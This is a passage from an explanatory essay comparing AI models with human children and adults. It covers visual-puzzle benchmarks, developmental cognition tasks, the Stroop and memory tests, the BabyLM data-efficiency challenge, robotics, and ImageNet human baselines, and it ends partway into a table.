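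More scores from people outside the companies would also help. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed four *BabyVision* scores, the highest of which was 68.5%, for Kimi K2.6. Developers had reported all four themselves, and nobody had verified them. The list doesn't make clear whether the models used tools. It puts Qwen3.5-27B at 44.6%, well above the 28.9% that Qwen reports for the newer Qwen3.6-27B without programs, so the test conditions probably differed.

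Another collection, Wizwand's *Multimodal Reasoning on BabyVision (test)*, includes runs from June in which a Claude Sonnet model scored between about 21% and 24%, even with techniques such as taking a majority vote over several answers. Moonshot AI's table doesn't include that model, so the runs don't contradict the table, but they suggest that high scores on these puzzles were far from universal by the summer.

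The developers also have some connection to the test. *BabyVision* lists Moonshot AI as the employer of five of its authors and Alibaba as the employer of one. There is no sign that this affected the results, and Moonshot AI ranked two competitors' models above its own. But if an outside group ran the newer models with and without tools, it would settle several of these questions at fairly low cost.

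Contamination is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues released the questions publicly, and many of the pictures were already on the web. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without using any of the actual questions. In the experiment with 1,400 puzzles, this kind of training raised the score by 4.8 points, but it used a small model and eight processors for about three days. A large company could probably get a far larger gain. Such training would produce a real skill, though possibly one limited to puzzles of these types.

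Results on other visual tests suggest that the skill may be limited. Moonshot AI also tested the five models on PerceptionBench, its own unpublished set of questions about basic visual perception, and the best score was 59.7%. *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, gives Kimi K3 46.0 for counting and 42.4 for visual reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 70 on both. None of these results comes with a human baseline, so the questions may be harder than those in *BabyVision*, and the models may not have had the same tools. Still, Kimi K3's 85.7% on *BabyVision* doesn't carry over to every visual task.

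The new scores also can't be converted into an age, because children took only the 20-question version and the newer models' published scores are for all 388 questions. Six-year-olds might get 70% on the full set, or 85%. In either case, Claude Fable 5 with Python would score higher than them, and Qwen3.8-27B without Python would score lower. Giving children the full set over several school days would provide the missing baseline.

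## Children's reasoning, language and understanding of other people

*LEVANTE-bench*, published in June 2026, has much better data than *BabyVision* or *KidVis*, neither of which tested children in enough detail to show how machines compare with children of different ages. Tan and colleagues gave multimodal models six tasks from a project that measures children's development, and compared the models' answers with 309,108 from the 1,547 children mentioned earlier.

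### Six tasks for children aged 5 to 12

In the vocabulary task, the child matches a word to one of four pictures, and in the sentence task, the child does the same with a whole sentence. The mathematics questions run from recognising numerals to fractions. In matrix reasoning, eight images form a pattern in a three-by-three grid and the child chooses the missing ninth. The other two tasks are mental rotation and a set of short stories about what people believe or feel.

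The models did fairly well at vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the mathematics questions that Tan and colleagues used to compare individual items. The models did badly at matrix reasoning, and every model scored at about chance on mental rotation. Neither rewording the instructions nor switching to models with extra training on spatial problems reliably improved performance on rotation. Specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the weakness seems specific to current multimodal models rather than general to neural networks.

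In mathematics, the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture, which most adults would probably call the easiest task on the test. As with the hidden blocks in *BabyVision*, the models presumably struggled to get the numbers from the picture.

The commercial models were GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Another 19 publicly downloadable models came from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families. No Claude model was tested, and neither was GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the large gains on *BabyVision* extend to mental rotation.

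The test conditions may also have lowered some models' scores. The researchers shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels and capped the commercial models' output at 2,048 tokens, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. Small models' scores also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The smallest Qwen model scored from 28% to 57% in mathematics, and a small InternVL model from 41% to 59% on the stories about beliefs and feelings. Differences that large could easily change a model's age equivalent by several years.

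### Comparing mistakes as well as scores

Two models can get the same score and make completely different mistakes. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each model at least ten times per question and compared its mix of answers with that of children of similar ability. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ d × ln(d / m)

where d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of the model's runs that chose it, and the sum covers all the options. A value of zero means that the two mixes are identical.

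Suppose 60% of the children answer a question correctly, 30% choose one tempting wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that gives the same answers in the same proportions has a divergence of zero. A second model is also right 60% of the time, but it picks the tempting option in 5% of runs and one of the less popular wrong options in 30%. Its divergence is about 0.45, although the two models have the same score.

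In mathematics, sentence understanding and the stories, the larger models' answers were closest to those of the most able children, and the smallest models' answers were closest to those of the least able, who were often younger. Some of the same researchers had also found that weaker models made mistakes like those of weaker children in DevBench, an earlier set of language tasks. These similarities do not by themselves show that models improve along the same path as children, because some of the match follows from the scores alone. A model that is nearly always right will resemble children who are nearly always right, whatever the reason for their success, and the same is true of models and children that guess.

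The vocabulary and matrix results are harder to dismiss. On these tasks, the fit depended mostly on the model, and for most models it was about equally good or bad at every level of ability. Calling such a model "like a seven-year-old" at matrix reasoning would therefore describe only its score.

### Letter-string analogies

Letter-string analogies are puzzles such as "If *ab* changes to *ac*, what should *gh* change to?" Most people say *gi*, because the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. People rarely say *gc*, although it fits the rule "replace the last letter with *c*". The puzzles need very little knowledge, which makes them convenient for comparing children with machines.

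Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave 15 of these puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch Montessori school, 62 adults and four language models. Five puzzles used the ordinary Latin alphabet, five used Greek letters, and five used an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols in a fixed order:

`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`

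In the symbol alphabet, the rule that turns *ab* into *ac* turns `@ %` into `@ !`, so `^ #` should become `^ ~`. Everyone could see the list while solving the puzzles, which used the same five rules in the same order for each alphabet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
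| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

With familiar letters, GPT-4o was close to the adults and well ahead of the children. With symbols, every model scored below the children, whose scores hardly changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) had tested older GPT models and adults on similar puzzles, and those models also had great difficulty with symbols.

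The models' scores may have fallen because they could not work out which symbol comes next. Stevenson and colleagues tested this by asking for the next or previous symbol directly. Llama 3.1 did badly, which probably accounts for much of its drop. Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, but it often failed to find the next symbol as part of a puzzle, and its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%.

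The models also made different mistakes from people. Children and adults never gave the literal answer (*gc* in the example above), which made up between 5% and 21% of the models' answers. Children's wrong answers were usually further from the right one than the models' were. When asked to change *mmnn* in the way that *cd* changes to *bd*, three children wrote just *mm* instead of *llnn*, and seem to have given up on the analogy. GPT-4o's typical wrong answer to this puzzle was *lmmn*, which applies part of the rule.

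The study's biggest weakness as a comparison is that the researchers limited the models' replies to ten tokens. That is enough for an answer but not for working it out in writing, whereas a child could look back at the list and count along it. In Firestone's terms, the low scores may reflect the models' performance under this limit more than their competence. Webb and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar alphabets by writing and running a program that numbers the letters. Stevenson and colleagues reply that children solve the puzzles very differently, which is surely true but doesn't affect who gets the right answer.

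The University of Amsterdam announced that children had "easily defeated AI" by 67% to 34%, and described the four models as leading. These figures cover only the symbol alphabet, and all four models date from 2024. Newer models that reason in writing before answering may well do much better, especially without the ten-token limit.

### Stories about false beliefs

In one false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble really is, while most five-year-olds answer correctly. The test measures one part of what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what other people think and feel.

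In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3 from three months earlier solved 93% of a set of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon showed that small changes to the stories could make the model fail. In one story, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate.

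Ullman objected that the model might be following the usual shape of these stories without keeping track of what the character knows. Kosinski's published version, from 2024, partly addressed this. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight versions, including some in which the character knows the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to pass a task. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, which he compared with the performance of six-year-olds in past studies. The GPT-3 version that had seemed to match nine-year-olds passed 20%. The model hadn't changed, so its "age" had depended mostly on the choice of stories and the strictness of the scoring. The children in those past studies had also answered different questions from the models.

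A team led by Max van Duijn avoided that last problem in 2023 by giving 11 models and children aged seven to ten the same tests. The tests covered false beliefs, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and figurative language. GPT models trained to follow instructions often scored higher than the children, while models trained only to predict text mostly failed.

By 2025 researchers were arguing partly about what such a score would have to show. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman pointed out that some researchers want a model to give the same answers as people, while others want it to arrive at them in the same way. A model could give the same answers through a different process.

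*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) includes stories with questions about what is really the case, how someone feels, and what someone wrongly believes. Children found some kinds of question harder than others, but the models did about equally well on all three. If the models reasoned as children do, one would expect them to have trouble with the same kinds of question. The evidence is fairly thin, since the task has only a few dozen questions. Tan and colleagues also note that most tests of theory of mind in language models use text alone, while children usually see a picture book. That may make the models' task easier, because the writer has already picked out the details that matter.

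### A rule that four-year-olds learn better than adults

A blicket detector is a box that lights up when the right blocks, called "blickets", are placed on top of it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets. Under the ordinary rule, any single blicket turns on the box. Psychologists call this the disjunctive rule, or OR rule. Under the unusual rule, called the conjunctive rule or AND rule, the box needs two blickets at once.

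*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared four-year-olds with university students. Some of each group first saw evidence for the AND rule, in the form of two blocks that did nothing separately but lit up the box together. Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. D and E each did nothing alone, but D and F together lit up the box. Someone who expects the OR rule will conclude that only F is a blicket, while someone who has learned the AND rule will conclude that D is one too.

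In the first round, 63% of the children who had seen evidence for the AND rule said that D was a blicket, compared with 22% of the adults. There were only 16 children in this group, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Children who had seen evidence for the OR rule called D a blicket only 19% of the time, so the children were not just saying yes to everything. The adults took the test during a lecture, for course credit, but they seem to have been paying attention, since 98% of their answers about F were correct when the OR rule applied.

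Lucas and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule, under which a person's confidence in an idea depends on both the new evidence and how plausible the idea seemed beforehand. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the evidence is ten times as likely under the AND rule as under the OR rule. An adult who initially gave the AND rule a 5% chance should now give it about 34%, and will still favor the OR rule. A child who started at 40% should now be at about 87%. The two can therefore reason equally well from the same evidence and disagree. The adult's starting point is sensible, since most things in everyday life work by the OR rule, and is a disadvantage only with things that don't.

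Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, extended the comparison to the ages in between. Preschoolers did better than school-age children, who did better than adolescents and adults. In a second experiment, on the reasons for people's behaviour, preschoolers and adolescents adopted an unusual explanation more readily than six-year-olds or adults. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, suggests that one purpose of a long childhood is to let children consider unlikely ideas, most of which will be wrong, while adults look after them.

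*Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes a similar result on another task, in which the obvious answer leads to a wrong conclusion. Young children explored more than adults and learned more about how things really worked. The paper also describes the evidence on whether children are more flexible in general as conflicting.

Human baselines therefore don't always rise with age. A machine that called D a blicket 40% of the time after the same AND evidence would do better than adults but worse than four-year-olds. On most of the other tasks so far, a machine that beats adults has also beaten children, but that needs checking for each task.

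### When adults choose their own tests

The adults in these experiments only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults experiment with an on-screen machine and four objects, two of which affected it. They called the objects "nexioms" to avoid reminding anyone of the earlier research.

The AND rule is harder to discover because the machine stays off when the objects are tested one by one, which reveals almost nothing. An efficient strategy is to put all four on the machine and then take away one at a time. Whenever the machine turns off, the missing object is necessary. This takes five tests, the theoretical minimum for the 32 explanations the researchers counted, since one test can at best rule out half of those remaining.

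Under the AND rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects. Among adults who watched a replay of those tests and their results, 45% succeeded. A third group planned their own tests but then saw the results of someone else's, and 12% of them succeeded, perhaps because the results weren't relevant to what they wanted to find out.

So adults can discover the unusual rule much more often than the earlier experiments suggested, and their failure in those experiments seems to come partly from having to rely on evidence that someone else chose. The new experiment included no children, so it doesn't show whether four-year-olds would still do better than adults if both groups could experiment. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let children explore a blicket machine. The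 children tried about as many actions under the AND rule (12.45 on average) as under the OR rule (12.39), but the researchers did not ask them which rule applied.

### Language models on blicket tasks

Language models have had mixed results with blickets. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz told the model that object A turned on a machine and object B did not. It correctly named A as the blicket, though the question practically contains the answer. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google model, on a range of experiments from developmental psychology. LaMDA did worst at causal reasoning, where it mostly failed to use the evidence about which blocks had turned on the machine.

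In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game and found that models did consistently worse under the AND rule. A simple program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions perfectly, so the AND rule could be discovered in the steps allowed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ambiguous evidence, most models preferred the OR rule even after seeing evidence against it, like adults but unlike four-year-olds.

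Samiei and colleagues later gave six models the same task they had given adults. The table shows how often each identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Group | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

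Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below the top humans under the AND rule, but they define the top humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 was 25 points ahead of the average adult. It also used slightly fewer tests when it succeeded, 10.4 compared with 11.2 for successful adults. GPT-5 made only 24 attempts per rule, on six different arrangements of objects, so its lead is less certain than it looks, but there is no sign that it was worse than ordinary adults. The other five models did far better with the OR rule than with the AND rule. All six models, including GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier.

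GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models inherit their preference for the OR rule from training text, most of which adults wrote. They considerably reduced this preference by having the model list possible explanations and then choose tests to eliminate them. This suggests that the models could reason about the AND rule but didn't consider it enough. It is less clear whether they got the preference from adults, because *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 other tasks about causes, and most of the models did not show the typical human biases.

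## Attention, memory, learning from little experience, and physical skill

Most of the tests so far involve asking a question and scoring the answer. They show little about how well a machine can follow an instruction that goes against a habit, remember what it has learned, learn from as little experience as a child has, or use a body.

### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in various colours and have to name the colour of the ink. If the word RED appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic for literate adults that a mismatch slows them down and occasionally makes them say the word instead. Psychologists use the task to measure executive control, which includes the ability to suppress an automatic response.

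PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes how Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using images of lists of up to 40 words. Going by the figures in TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, when the words named a different color from the one they were printed in, GPT-4o's error rate was 9% with five words, 43% with ten, 78% with twenty and 85% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 24% with twenty words and 76% with forty. People get about 5% wrong, even in tests that last up to an hour.

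The models did even worse when a list mixed matching and mismatched words, and their accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. This is probably why Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower scores for the 40-word lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

The models failed when they had to ignore a word that they could read. They named the colours of strings of X almost perfectly. They also read the words with hardly a mistake, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Long lists and difficulty seeing the colours therefore don't fully explain the failures.

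Critics complained that the models were out of date when the study appeared in 2026. The researchers had tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample in September 2025 and found only "slight" improvements. This partly answers the objection, but those models are now about a year old too. The human figure seems to be a general one for the Stroop task, because the journal's summary doesn't mention testing people on the same images.

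Another dispute is about whether models should be allowed to use tools. GPT-5 can write a program to identify the colours, and then it makes no mistakes. Patel replies that this avoids the test, as people would if they blurred their vision so they couldn't read. He seems right about programs, but his decision to rule out written reasoning as well is harder to justify. Many current models normally reason in writing before they answer, so forbidding it may hide control they do have.

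Patel and colleagues attribute the low scores to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which they say lacks a mechanism for enforcing a goal. But Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, in which case the low scores don't establish a fixed limit of the design. He expects that models trained this way would improve only at this task. Researchers could test that by giving a trained model a different task with the same kind of conflict.

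*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 54 downloadable models on written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data from earlier studies. Its Stroop task used colour labels instead of coloured ink, so the models didn't have to interpret a picture.

| Task | Measure | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
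| Flanker (find the middle symbol in a row) | Extra errors when its neighbours conflict with it | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Go/no-go (respond to one colour only) | Responses to the wrong colour | 21.4% | 25.4% |

The Stroop gap appeared in every family of models, even though the people were under time pressure and the models were not. The other two differences are small enough that they could come from the choice of models. The models may therefore be weak mostly at ignoring words, which language models are trained to predict, rather than at attention in general. All the models had at most 141 billion parameters, and 51 of the 54 answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to the best commercial systems.

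Models also have trouble abandoning a rule that has stopped working. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule (colour, shape or number) and is told only whether each choice was right. After ten to fifteen cards, the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70–80% right. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that six models from 2024 all scored well below that, even when the instructions spelled out a simple strategy. Two models that reasoned in writing did no better, though reasoning helped with the flanker task.

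### Memory within one session

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and do something with it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the text it can take in at once. De Langis and colleagues gave the same six models a set of standard memory tests. The human scores are rough estimates from published research.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
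| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one two places back | 68–89% | 91% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one three places back | 67–85% | 75% |

A typical person can repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The models do much better than this on the forward test, but the digits stay in their context throughout, while the person hears each digit once and has to remember it. A person with the digits on a sheet of paper could read out all 50 with almost no mistakes, and could read 15 backwards almost as easily. By that standard, the models' trouble with reversal is more surprising than their success at forward repetition.

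On a similar test of remembering letters while checking equations, Hou and colleagues' models averaged 58%, against 76% for people, which seems to contradict one of these results. But their panel included some very small models, and the average mostly reflects the weaker ones. The models that passed the easiest level of the test did not score below people.

The letter-matching test, called n-back, is useful because the earlier letters stay in the model's context, so forgetting is unlikely to explain its errors. In the sequence G, V, G, the third letter matches the one two places back, but in G, V, K it doesn't. The models tested by Hou and colleagues wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The models either compared the wrong positions or misunderstood the task. Research by Hu and Lewis, which Hou and colleagues cite, suggests that misunderstanding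 explains at least some of these failures.

Keeping everything in view can even cause mistakes. If a nurse reads out a patient's blood pressure every ten minutes and then asks for the latest reading, the older readings are distractions. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could report the current value of something that had changed repeatedly. Accuracy fell steadily as the values got longer, to near zero for most models. The paper compares this to the word-length effect in people, who remember fewer items when the words are long, and concludes that a larger context window doesn't by itself solve the problem.

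People are more prone than models to at least one kind of memory error. After studying a list such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake* and *dream*, many people wrongly remember having seen *sleep*. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, people falsely recognised such related words 46 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, while the difference for models was 16 points. Oddly, the models made this mistake even though they could look back at the list. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a small effect in models, with false recognition of 11.4% for related words and 5.3% for others.

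### Keeping what was learned for weeks

An ordinary language model keeps nothing from a session once it ends, because answering questions doesn't change the network. It can recall an enormous number of facts from its training data, but it can't permanently add what it learns from a user. Developers compensate by having the software that runs the model save notes and insert the relevant ones into later sessions.

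People keep what they learn, although imperfectly. Around 1880 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and tested how much less effort he needed to relearn them later. After a month he saved only about a fifth of the original effort. People remember meaningful material much longer. A new employee shown round an office will usually remember most of what matters a month later.

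Direct comparisons over such periods are hard to find. Hou and colleagues used a word-list test that includes a real delay for people, but the models only received a label saying that the delayed stage had begun. Over the test's five learning rounds, people remembered about 1.5 more words each round, while the models' recall fell slightly. The list stayed in the models' input throughout, so they had no need to learn it, and the result provides almost no evidence about lasting memory.

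A better test would teach people and AI systems the same unfamiliar procedures, then question both a month later. A model with no saved notes would do about as well as someone who had missed the lessons. A model with notes would be scored partly on whether it had saved the right information and could find it again, so a fair comparison would let people use notes too.

### How many words a child hears

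Estimates based on day-long recordings in homes suggest that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20–70 million by age ten and 26–91 million by thirteen. Researchers often round up to 100 million, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses as a child's total up to about age twelve.

Before the mixed training on text and images mentioned earlier, Moonshot AI had already trained the network behind *Kimi K2.5* on 15 trillion tokens of text alone. An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average. Counting only that first stage gives

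15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

11 trillion words / 100 million words ≈ 110,000

The model was therefore trained on roughly 110,000 times as many words as a generous estimate of what a twelve-year-old has heard. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many. The conversion is rough because the training text also includes other languages and computer code.

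The ratio compares how many words each learner received, not how many it needed. Kimi K2.5 can write programs and answer questions about graduate-level science, which few twelve-year-olds can do. To compare how efficiently they learn, we would need to know how much a machine can learn from the number of words a child receives.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition that began in 2023. In the main English track, called Strict, teams train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers now also limit repetition, because they consider dozens of passes through the same material unrealistic for a child (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). A model in the Strict track can process up to a billion words in total, or ten passes through its material.

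Even so, the standard training text is less like what a child hears than its length suggests. Only 29 million of its 100 million words come from recordings of people talking to children. Another 26 million come from children's stories, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and the rest from film subtitles and adult conversation. The text is also already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find them in a stream of sound.

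One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the BLiMP paper, individual adults agreed with the official answers 88.6% of the time, and their majority vote matched those answers 96.4% of the time.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English entry on the 2026 BabyLM competition leaderboard had scored 80.75% by 6 May 2026. After correction for guessing, that is about 80% of the individual adults' score [(80.75 − 50) / (88.6 − 50)]. The best Dutch and Chinese entries, each trained on only 50 million words, scored 81.70% and 78.60% on separate tests in those languages. All three scores were interim.

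So a machine can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, and most of the 110,000-fold excess must go towards learning other things. It is less clear that the machine learns grammar as well as a child does, because the human test scores come from adults, not twelve-year-olds.

Charpentier and colleagues hoped to replace some of the tests that require extra training with direct questions, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn a task from instructions or a few examples. They cite research suggesting that a key mechanism for this ability develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A twelve-year-old can usually learn the rules of a simple card game from a short explanation.

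Many teams in 2025 ordered the material from easy to hard, as a school would, but changes to the network's design or training method worked better. One of the winning models learned by filling in gaps in a text rather than always predicting the next word.

### Evolution and the senses

One objection to these comparisons is that word counts leave out what a child inherits from evolution, which has shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years.

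Evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, some 80,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't contain anything like a library of facts or sentences, but they could contain a very good method of learning, along with tendencies such as paying attention to faces and voices. A language model also starts with a learning method, which engineers improved over decades of trial and error, and nobody counts those decades as training data.

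The argument from the senses uses much larger numbers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularised a calculation like this one. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have roughly 2 million fibres, and if each carries one byte per second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. By this measure, the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

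However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour looking at a bedroom ceiling produces as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so language can't depend on those 115 terabytes. Blind children still have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, any of which might make words easier to learn.

Attempts to give models some of this experience have had limited success. BabyLM allowed teams to add pictures, but Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models, and that models combining text and images remained difficult to train. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used video from cameras worn by three infants aged about 6 to 32 months. From 478 hours of recordings, the researchers selected 138 hours in which someone was speaking. Their small model beat GPT-4o on some tasks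 involving numbers, but they had also trained it on thousands of examples of most of the tests, including 13,700 counting problems. They had tested adults on the tasks but not yet children.

### Robots against people

*BabyVLM-V2* takes its tasks from a standard assessment of infants but leaves out the part on movement, since its model has no body. Testing physical skill, where Moravec thought machines were furthest behind, requires robots.

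Machines' clearest victories over people have come in drone racing, in which pilots steer small drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time by about half a second. An equally skilled opponent could easily have won 15 of the 25 races, so the results show that Swift raced at champion level but not that it was clearly better than the champions.

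Swift had learned mainly in simulation and raced on a single indoor track. The pilots had a week to practise there, but they could also have flown a different course in different light, which might have defeated Swift. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi, beating three former champions of a professional league. It relied on one forward-facing camera, which made the contest fairer. Both drones were built for racing and can't do anything else.

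Table tennis is harder to automate because the opponent chooses where the ball goes. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people of varying skill. It beat all seven beginners and six of the eleven intermediate players but lost to all eleven advanced players, which puts it at about the level of a decent amateur. Like the drones, the robot was trained for one game, and the matches used slightly modified rules because it couldn't serve.

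General-purpose robots have a much harder job, because even a simple chore involves objects they haven't seen before. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, tidied clothes away and made beds, with mixed success. The same model was used for all these chores, so it was far more general than the racing drones, but much less reliable.

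The company scored π0.5 by how much of each chore it completed and didn't time people doing the same work. An ordinary adult would presumably finish nearly all of each chore, and faster. Asking a few ten-year-olds to tidy the same kitchens would be cheap and would give household robots a human baseline like those the drones and the table-tennis arm already have.

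## Recognising images, faces and speech

Researchers have for years had human baselines for naming what is in a photograph, judging whether two photographs show the same person, and transcribing speech. Between 2015 and 2018, they reported machine results at or near human level on all three tasks.

### ImageNet and the 5.1% figure

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed each year on a part of it with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each test picture has one official label, and a system may name five categories. The top-five error is the share of pictures whose official label is not among the five. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, which have their own categories. Five random guesses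 would include the official label only 0.5% of the time, so the scores need no correction for chance.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a test that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran to find out how well a person could do. Each picture appeared beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. Karpathy practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, at about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came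 from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

Karpathy writes that people sometimes jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". Less practised people do far worse than he does. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people without training, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet was therefore already better than the typical beginner in 2012.

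In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They believed this was the first published result to beat the human figure, Karpathy's 5.1%. But his figure came from 1,500 pictures and has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of less than 0.2 points is too small to show that the machine was better. The researchers also cautioned that their result didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. The same team's ResNet won that year's contest with an error rate of 3.57%, a clearer lead over Karpathy.

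About 37% of Karpathy's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between the test's 120 or so breeds of dog, and 24% came from not thinking of a category. None came from failing to recognise a small or thin object, which accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes. Someone who knew more about dog breeds and remembered the categories better might have had an error rate below Karpathy's 5.1%, which machines would have taken longer to beat.

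### Five people with more training

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a much more careful comparison. Under its new marking scheme, a person or model had one guess per picture, which counted as right if it named anything in the picture. About 18% of the pictures had more than one valid label.

Five of the researchers then trained for about two months. They wrote a guide to the categories, had 100 example pictures of each category, and consulted a dog expert. Each researcher labelled 2,000 pictures, which took a median of 36 hours. Half the pictures came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by closely following the original procedure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

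| | Original, all | New set, all | Original, objects only | New set, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
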